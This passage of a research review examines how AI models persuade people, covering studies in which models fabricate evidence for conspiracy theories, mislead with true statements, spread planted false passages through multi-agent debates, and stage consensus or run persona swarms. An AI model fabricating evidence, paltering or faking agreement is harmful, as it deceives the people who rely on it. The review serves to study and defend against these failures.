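In a much larger and more detailed study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position. The study covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The positions were mostly policy opinions, which are not true or false in the way a rumour is, so the results bear on misinformation only indirectly.

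Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to provide plenty of facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, including reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, much less than public worry about personalised propaganda would suggest.

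Models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in this effect.

Talking to a model was also more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. ED2D's users may miss some of this benefit because they read a finished transcript and can't ask about the point that bothers them. But a transcript contains far more information than a 200-word message.

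### More claims, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

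In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The inaccuracy may be a side effect of asking for so many facts, since a model that runs out of good evidence can make some up. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this when they told one model to use fabricated information and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive.

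### AI against expert persuaders

If the quantity of information matters so much, AI should have an advantage over people, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations to compare several recent models with human persuaders, who competed for cash prizes. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

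The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

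The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

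This fits the idea that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, but the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so their effects can't be separated. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation (estimated from the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report) and still matched an AI that made 12.

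Participants seemed almost unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is probably the study's most discouraging result for anyone hoping that the truth will win because people recognise it.

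AI was also better at persuading people to donate money, at least in small amounts. After talking to an AI, people gave an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than after talking to a professional canvasser.

### How long the effects last

| Study | Subject | Delay | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
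| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political issues | About 10 months | 14% |

In the 2026 follow-up, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also tested the effect on donations again after about four and a half months and could not detect one.

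The effects lasted longer in the conspiracy study than in the other experiments. A belief about whether something happened may be more stable than an opinion about policy, because people keep hearing arguments about policy from all sides. The debunking conversations also addressed the evidence each person gave, and someone who has lost their main reason for a belief may find it hard to return to it. None of these experiments tested either explanation. A debate about a rumour has a similar subject to the conspiracy study, but it doesn't answer the reader's own reasons, so it would be optimistic to assume that its effects last as long.

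### Arguing for the conspiracy theory

The 2024 study had the AI argue only for the accurate side. In the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned the AI to either debunk a theory or argue for it, which they call "bunking." The four experiments involved 3,996 Americans who were unsure about the theories they discussed. An automated check rated 91% of these theories false and 2% true.

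The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and allowed it to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

Debunking caused large changes in belief more often than bunking did, which the averages don't show. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7% that far. It seems that bunking more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

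People also liked the bunking AI better than the debunking AI. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues point out that all the participants had chosen a theory they found partly credible, so the bunking AI was agreeing with them and the debunking AI was telling them they were wrong. A company that used these ratings to choose between the two AIs would have picked the one that misled people.

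The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, and its effects were about the same as in the first experiment.

One participant in this experiment put the chance that the government was spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49%. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for the claim, the participant was 99% sure. After a second conversation, in which another copy of the model explained that such trails are ordinary condensation, the figure fell to 10%.

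### Correcting people afterwards

Everyone who had talked to a bunking AI was then corrected. They read that the AI had probably misled them, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before the bunking conversation. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

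Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than undid the bunking, which is right relative to people's original beliefs. But the false arguments may have had some lasting effect. The correction was itself a debunking conversation, and people in the first experiment who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief. For people who had first heard the case for it, the drop was about six points smaller. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of conversation were not identical.

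The corrections also came within minutes and named the source of the false claims. Outside an experiment, someone who spends ten minutes with a persuasive chatbot will usually get no correction, or get one much later. More encouragingly, people in the fourth experiment also received a correction after debunking, and it did not reverse the debunking's effect. A second look at the evidence apparently weakens false arguments more than accurate ones.

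### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues used the standard GPT-4o again but told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The table compares the three versions. Claims count as false if the automated fact-checker scored them below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
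|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

This truth constraint cut the standard model's bunking effect by almost two-thirds. It had no detectable effect on debunking, presumably because debunking didn't depend on falsehoods.

It worked partly because the model stopped doing what it was told. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, it did not really argue for the theory. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up making the case against, and belief in these conversations *fell* by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, bunking still worked, but it kept only 64% of the standard model's effect. That is roughly 7.7 points, and the two groups together give

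$$0.85\times 7.7-0.15\times 14.4\approx 4.4$$

which is close to the 4.6 that Costello and colleagues measured. So weaker arguments took the effect from about 12 points to about 8, and the model's changes of side took it down from there. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model did not comply, but by this estimate slightly more than half of it came from the weaker arguments.

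A single sentence in a prompt is not a serious defence against someone who wants to deceive, because they can leave it out. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It shows that the model could distinguish its false claims from its true ones well enough to stop making most of the false ones.

### Misleading people with true statements

The truthful model still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. The false claims it still made, a little under one per conversation, may explain some of this. But in all three experiments, most claims in the bunking conversations were accurate, and the most accurate quarter of those conversations raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively.

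Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A persuader can choose only the suggestive facts, leave out the context, or put two unrelated facts next to each other and let the listener connect them. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination put two such facts in a single sentence.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that 1,600 people in a certain country died within a month of receiving a new vaccine, that the health authority has opened an investigation, and that the manufacturer can't be sued. A fact-checker would find all three statements true, but the chatbot left out that a million elderly people received the vaccine. If 2% of people that age die each year, we would expect about 1,700 of them to die in any month even without the vaccine, so 1,600 deaths are not a sign of danger.

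Checking each statement misses this because the error is in the conclusion they suggest. Costello and colleagues distinguish *local* truth, the truth of each claim, from *global* truth, the truth of the argument as a whole. The automated checks in many fact-checking systems are local. For example, the vaccine argument would get a perfect faithfulness score from Tool-MAD if the retrieved documents contained all three statements.

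An opponent in a debate could do better because it could supply the missing million. That is a good reason to include one, but none of these conversation experiments did. The opponent would also have to know or find the relevant fact, and a search based on the words of the claim may not turn it up.

### Some models refuse

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models at the time, with their normal safeguards, and again gave them permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue *for* the theory. The last column shows the change in the percentage of people who would publish a post supporting it.

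| Model | Tried to persuade | False claims | Change in belief | Change in supportive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. The other three models mostly complied, and raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They were also good at debunking, lowering belief by 17 to 25 points.

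All four models were advanced, so general ability clearly didn't determine whether a model would mislead people. GPT-5.2's behaviour must come from choices its developer made, and the other developers could presumably make similar ones. These companies update their models often, so the ranking may already be out of date.

Of the three models that complied, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but this result agrees with the 2025 finding that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

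Pooling all four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference. A campaign to make people trust AI fact-checkers could therefore also make them easier to mislead.

### What people would post

The mock social media posts in the fourth experiment showed a different pattern from the belief ratings. After a debunking conversation, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points, so participants had not just become reluctant to post. After a bunking conversation with one of the three compliant models, the share who would publish a supportive post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was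 statistically significant.

Costello and colleagues estimate that debunking shifted posts about 28 times as much as bunking across all participants, and about three times as much when the model did as instructed. The second figure better reflects how people respond, because the first includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 was told to argue for the theory but argued against it.

Debunking affected posts more than bunking did even among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the AI's position, so belief doesn't explain the gap. One likely reason is reputation, since sharing something false can be embarrassing. Someone who privately suspects that the Moon landing was faked may still not want to say so under their own name.

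The ED2D experiment does not show the same advantage for truth in sharing, since its wrong debates changed willingness to share false claims at least as much as its correct ones did. Its groups were small, and Han and colleagues asked only whether people would share the claim, whereas writing a post may make people think harder about how they will look. The advantage is promising but will remain unsettled until someone repeats the test with real posts.

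### Does the truth have an advantage?

The belief results support a pessimistic reading. On average, an AI that was free to lie was about as effective at raising uncertain people's belief in mostly false theories as at lowering it. People can't check a dozen claims during a conversation, so a false claim that looks like evidence persuades them as well as a true one. ED2D's readers also moved about as far towards its wrong verdicts as towards its correct ones, which fits this reading.

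The same data can also be read optimistically. Debunking produced more of the very large changes and had much more effect on what people would post. Corrections reversed the effects of bunking (arguing for the false belief) but left those of debunking in place. Requiring a model to be truthful removed most of its ability to mislead people and almost none of its ability to correct them, and one company's model mostly refused to mislead people.

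These readings are compatible because they concern different situations. The truth has little built-in advantage over an AI whose operator wants to deceive, at least with people who are undecided and have no one to contradict the AI. Costello and colleagues did not test convinced sceptics, who may be much harder to win over to a conspiracy theory. The truth can have a considerable advantage when the operator wants accurate answers and builds the system to give them. A fact-checking organisation could get that advantage by requiring its AI to be truthful. ED2D can't simply adopt that requirement, because it always assigns one team to defend the wrong answer. If that team could make only accurate statements, it would sometimes have to mislead readers with them or give up, and giving up may be the most useful thing it could do for readers.

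## How false evidence and staged agreement corrupt a debate

A debate can mislead people even when no agent is trying to deceive. One agent may pass on something false it has read. If the others then agree, readers may think a weak claim has been well tested.

### One false passage among three agents

Becker and colleagues studied false evidence using 1,142 questions on commonsense, general knowledge and ethics. For each question, a language model wrote a false statement supporting a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, propaganda and satire. The researchers gave agents these passages as extra information, without warning them that it might be wrong.

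A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the subject. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually changed it by at most six points. The style of the false passage made little difference, and a plain false sentence lowered accuracy about as much as propaganda did.

To find out whether debate protects against this, we need to compare it with something that has received the same false information. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an agent gets it right 80% of the time normally but only 30% of the time after reading a false passage. If three agents answer independently and take a vote, their accuracy depends on how many of them read the passage:

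| Agents who read the false passage | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 74% |
| Two | 43% |
| Three | 22% |

Suppose that three agents, one of them misinformed, debate the question and get it right 70% of the time. A vote with no discussion would have been right 74% of the time, because the two agents that never saw the false passage usually outvote the third. Comparing the debate only with a misinformed agent working alone, which is right 30% of the time, would make the debate look helpful even though it did worse than a vote. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each debate with a vote among three agents, the same number of which had read the false passage.

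With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting. On the ethics questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better than voting. GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS benefited on all three subjects, while Llama 3.3 benefited less consistently and did worse with debate on the commonsense questions.

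Even so, debate did not recover most of the lost accuracy. When all three agents had read the false passage, their debates were 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had never seen it.

### How the error spreads

The misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed more often, which gave them more chances to change another agent's answer. When an agent disagreed with a misinformed agent, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than the answer of any other agent it disagreed with.

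Other agents also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each round (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). One of the rules that Becker and colleagues tested made this problem worse by taking the last speaker's answer as the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, a vote at the end of the debate beat that rule by 6 to 13 points on the ethics questions and, for one model, on the commonsense questions.

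On the commonsense questions, a true passage kept more of its effect than a false one when only one of the three agents received it. The true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement seen when all three received it, while the false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the damage seen when all three received it. This difference was smaller on the general knowledge questions, and one model did not show it there at all.

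The simplest remedy was to tell the agents, in one sentence, that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three had read the false passage, this warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points with voting, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never helped, and it lowered accuracy on the ethics questions for two models. Becker and colleagues suggest that the fourth agent spoke too late, after the others had stated their answers.

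These figures probably exaggerate the danger from an average false web page. For the debates, the researchers used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer. On the commonsense and ethics questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage as the others. The agents could also change their answers, whereas ED2D's debaters have to keep to their side.

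### Planting evidence for a fact-checker to find

The passages in that experiment represent what a search might return, and some people have a motive to plant false material where a search will find it. Becker and colleagues cite Du, Bosselut and Manning, who found that fabricated evidence can sharply reduce the accuracy of automated fact-checkers. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who found that false text written by language models can contaminate the sources that question-answering systems rely on.

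Researchers have proposed several defences. ARGUS checks messages between agents for misleading information and corrects it before it affects the outcome. CrAM adjusts a model's attention to each document according to the document's credibility. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal studied how to train models to resist harmful persuasion while still accepting good corrections. A fact-checker needs both abilities, because a model that never changes its answer can't use evidence to correct a mistake.

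People already plant false material outside the laboratory. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a sham US policy institute that a marketing company set up on behalf of Israel's government. The institute published over 100 reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

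According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from a Russia-linked fake video about a candidate for the US Senate in 2026.

ED2D searches only Wikipedia, where planting a false sentence is probably harder than putting one on a new website, because volunteer editors can remove it and every change stays in the page's public history. But an editor may well accept a false sentence that cites a story in a real newspaper, and the Iranian operation produced such stories.

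An attacker could also predict where to plant false evidence. ED2D takes its search terms from the claim, so someone about to spread a rumour can work out which articles the system is likely to fetch. If the rumour is about an obscure official or a small company, few editors may be watching the page and the model may lack the information to reject the false evidence. University of Arizona News' *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports that seven older models were all more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics.

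Once ED2D retrieves the false sentence, both teams work from it. This most resembles the condition in which all three of Becker and colleagues' agents had read the false passage. The team defending the truth would still argue its side, but it would have only its memory to set against a written source, and the judges might reasonably prefer the source. This is all inference from ED2D's design, since Han and colleagues did not test it with planted evidence. Its 78% accuracy on the Snopes claims is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a claim for which someone had planted false evidence.

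### When people follow a group of agents

Agreement between agents can also influence people directly. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that people moved further towards the opinions of a group of agents than towards those of a single agent. People also felt more pressure to conform to a group, especially when it disagreed with them. Younger participants were more easily influenced.

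Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested whether people would follow an AI that changed its mind in front of them. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had a GPT-4.1 agent encourage them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second agent, Yuu, joined the chat, and the first agent tried to persuade it too. Yuu was doubtful at first. In two conditions it changed its mind in the third of five turns, and in another it never did. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

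The table shows how much participants' attitudes changed on a five-point scale, compared with participants who talked only to the persuading agent. The figures are calculated from the differences Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Second agent | Attitude change compared with no second agent |
|---|---|
| Persuaded, after a friendly chat | +0.27 |
| Persuaded, no chat | −0.16 |
| Never persuaded, after a friendly chat | −0.36 |

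Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People were clearly more persuaded when Yuu gave in than when it held out, by 0.63 points among those who had chatted with it first. But the experiment did not show that a persuaded agent works better than no second agent. The evidence is stronger that an agent that stays unconvinced makes persuasion less effective, which is encouraging for debate.

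Participants also reported a jump in how far they accepted the advice when Yuu was persuaded. They gave these ratings afterwards, while rereading the conversation, and had earlier practised identifying when an agent had been persuaded, so they may have been describing what they thought was supposed to happen. Yuu's early doubts had also kept their acceptance low, and part of the jump only made up for that. Most people already think eating well is a good idea, so the results may not apply to disputed facts.

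Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, did test factual statements, along with questions of value such as policy preferences. Their 127 participants from the UK and US talked to three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. They reported their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 at the start and through four rounds of discussion. Lee and Lee assigned each person to one of three groups:

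- **Majority:** all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout.
- **Minority:** one agent disagreed and two agreed.
- **Gradual switch:** one agent disagreed at first, a second joined it in round three, and the last joined in round four.

On factual statements, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with the participant. The change was larger than in the gradual-switch group by a Hedges *g* of 0.68 to 1.06, a medium to large effect. Confidence also rose faster than with a lone dissenter (*g* of 0.67 to 0.80 midway through). By the end, people in the gradual-switch group were more confident than those who faced a lone dissenter throughout (*g* of about 0.77). Lee and Lee suggest that watching agents switch sides one by one can feel like watching evidence accumulate. The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value.

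Lee and Lee conclude that the pattern of agreement influences people independently of what the agents say. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because three agents arguing against someone will usually supply more arguments than one. Hackenburg and colleagues' work on political persuasion suggests that the extra arguments could account for much of the difference. A cleaner test would give everyone the same arguments and vary only how many agents appeared to make them.

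The large effect sizes also include opinion changes in either direction, and some participants moved away from the agents' position. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held their own view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents who agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously. Some also became suspicious when agents changed position without explanation. A manipulator would therefore have to make the agreement look natural.

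### How a staged debate could sell a falsehood

Suppose a company wants to convince people that its vitamin pills prevent flu, so it publishes a debate between two AI agents. One argues that the pills work and cites a small study. The other objects that the pills are expensive and that some people dislike the taste, but never mentions that larger studies found no benefit. The first agent replies that a month's supply costs less than a day off sick. The second concedes this, and a panel of AI judges unanimously declares that the pills prevent flu.

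A reader who doubted the pills has now seen a sceptic raise objections and lose. The reader may conclude that there were no better objections, when in fact the company chose an opponent who wouldn't make them. Lee and Lee call this kind of staged agreement "consensus theater". They also warn of "trust laundering", in which one agent introduces a plausible but false source, others repeat it, and people believe it because so many agents seem to accept it.

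Costello and colleagues' truth constraint would not prevent this. Every statement in the vitamin debate could be accurate, including the opponent's remarks about price and taste, because the deception comes from leaving out an objection.

Researchers have tested some parts of this scenario but not the whole:

| Part of the scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A debate that reaches the wrong verdict misleads readers | Shown: ED2D's wrong debates lowered accuracy by about 17 points |
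| Unanimous agents change opinions faster | Shown by Lee and Lee, though their unanimous agents probably gave more arguments too |
| A sceptic who gives in persuades people more than one who holds out | Shown by Sasaki and Inaba for healthy eating |
| A sceptic who gives in persuades people more than having no sceptic | Not shown: the difference was not significant |
| A deliberately weak opponent makes a falsehood more convincing than a one-sided message | Inferred |

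The last row matters most because, if true, it would make a staged debate more dangerous than an ordinary advertisement. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing it with their detective stories, but they had no single-adviser group for comparison.

A debate that nobody staged can produce much the same transcript as a staged one. If a search finds plenty of material for a false claim and almost none against it, the opposing team may fall back on weak objections.

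### Crowds of AI personas

Someone can also fake agreement outside a debate, using social media accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns about groups of AI agents that have persistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions with very little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these personas, which could make a fringe opinion look like common sense by posting in different communities and liking one another's posts.

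Staged agreement is dangerous because people reasonably treat agreement between strangers as evidence. If a hundred people independently report that a bridge has closed, it probably has. But when one operator controls all hundred accounts, their reports should count as only one, and readers can't easily tell.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond, and there is little evidence of fully autonomous swarms so far. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components of such swarms are emerging, but that nobody has shown that complete systems are widely used. It distinguishes these swarms from sets of AI personas that people still direct. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. The "beliefs" that changed were variables in the simulation, so the study shows that software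 can run such a campaign, but not that it would persuade people.

Several researchers doubt that the effects will be large. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that traditional sources of influence overshadowed generative AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* summarises their reasons, including the difficulty of reaching the intended audience and of persuading large numbers of people. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

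The best evidence for the doubters is an experiment with 3,160 people by Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the general point that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

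Kalla tested one chatbot, so we can't infer from the result what a crowd of apparently independent accounts could do. The result is also less reassuring about corrupted debates, because someone who enters a claim on a fact-checking website has chosen to listen and wants an answer. That situation is more like Kalla's open conversation than the eight weeks of hints.

Propaganda may also work without changing anyone's beliefs, in which case experiments that measure only belief would miss its effect. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two researchers at Clemson University discuss fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president that a Russian campaign spread through social media and into Google searches. They argue that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about.

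### What might protect a debate

Telling people that they are reading AI-generated text is the easiest safeguard to add, but it is probably not enough. Han and colleagues warned participants that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and the wrong debates still misled them.

People may also get used to AI partners. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents spent 40 rounds trying to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. At first, people resisted wording from partners they believed were AI, but they gradually gave in to the pressure to conform. When three-quarters of the group were agents, it settled on the agents' way of describing the shape. The task had no right answer, so this shows conformity rather than error.

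More specific disclosure might work better. Lee and Lee suggest telling users whether the agents share tools, a memory or search sources, pointing out when they reuse the same evidence, and recording why an agent changed its mind. For ED2D, honest disclosure would mean telling readers that one model wrote both sides, chose the winner and took its evidence from one website. Nobody has yet tested whether such a notice makes readers more careful, and a dishonest operator would leave it out.

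Outsiders can detect some coordination without the operator's help. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) combined a detector of AI-written messages with patterns across users, times and topics, and found artificial campaigns that the research team had hidden in real data. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for such patterns instead of judging whether each post is true, though they expect attackers to learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements.

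Checking several sources is a better defence against planted evidence, as long as the sources are independent. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently for AI systems to find. A system that counted websites would count these copies as overwhelming agreement. It would need to trace each report to its origin and count copies of the same story once. Giving each debater a different search tool, as Tool-MAD does, also makes it less likely that one false page will reach every agent.

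Using different models can help with a different problem, which is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of *n* judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.8, this is 5/4.2, or about 1.2 judges. If different models brought the correlation down to 0.3, it would be about 2.3. (Han and colleagues do not report the correlation between ED2D's judges, so these values are only illustrations.)

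But using different models won't help much if they all read the same false page. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, a relevant false passage made all three models less accurate on every subject, though the researchers did not test debates that mixed the models. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably add a second source of evidence before a second model. The one-sentence warning is worth adding in any case, since it costs almost nothing.

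The last option is to give no verdict when the evidence is too fragile. A developer could test for this by rerunning the debate with each source removed in turn. If removing one Wikipedia article changes the verdict from true to false, the verdict depends on that article alone. With five sources, this would take six debates per claim, so it might be practical only for claims that are spreading quickly or could do serious harm.

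DeVerna and colleagues' experiment suggested that an unexplained verdict of "not enough evidence" can backfire. Telling readers that the verdict depends on a single article, and linking to it, would be more useful because they could then look at the article and its sources themselves.

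## What systems in public use show

There is very little evidence on how debate systems perform outside experiments. Han and colleagues do not report how many people have used ED2D's public website, what those people asked or whether they believed the answers. Their paper lists real-time deployment as future work.

Among systems with good field data, the closest to AI debate are on X, which publishes its Community Notes records. People there also publicly ask chatbots to check posts. An AI in these systems usually gives one answer, and no second AI argues against it.

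### How AI-written notes get onto X

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose community notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the process from the inside, since they run Community Notes. X sends the programs lists of posts that users have requested a note on or asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. A new program must first pass quality checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its recent record:

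$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{notes rated helpful}-\text{notes rated unhelpful}}{\text{all notes}}$$

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

Human raters still decide which notes appear, and a majority is not enough. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts each rating as

$$\text{rating}\approx\mu+i_{\text{rater}}+i_{\text{note}}+f_{\text{rater}}\times f_{\text{note}}$$

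Here μ is the average rating and *i*₍rater₎ is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint, *f*₍rater₎, comes from past ratings and in practice closely follows left–right politics. *f*₍note₎ is how much the note appeals to one side. The note's helpfulness score is *i*₍note₎, and X shows the note if this score is high enough.

For example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. Both groups rate note A 0.8 out of 1 on average. The larger group rates note B 1.0 on average, and the smaller group rates it 0.2. Note B has the higher simple average (0.84), but its ratings fit the formula 0.6 − 0.4 × viewpoint. The algorithm therefore scores note B at 0.6 and note A at 0.8, before subtracting the overall average from both.

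Unlike ED2D, Community Notes has no opposing debaters, but its judges have a record of disagreeing with one another. This probably protects against shared bias better than using ED2D's judges, which are all copies of one model, although it is also slow and leaves many notes without a decision.

### Whether AI notes are better

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 appeared on X, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months, and only 13.1% of its 1,614 notes appeared, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts.

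Neither comparison is quite fair. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, so R Street Institute's figures may partly reflect easier posts. In Li and Bakker's test, the AI had to wait for those flags, so people usually wrote first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the algorithm pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

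Individual ratings avoid much of this problem. Li and Bakker found that politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two tied in 71% of comparisons, the AI note scored higher in 15.8%, and the human note scored higher in 13.2%. AI notes therefore seem slightly more acceptable to raters than human notes.

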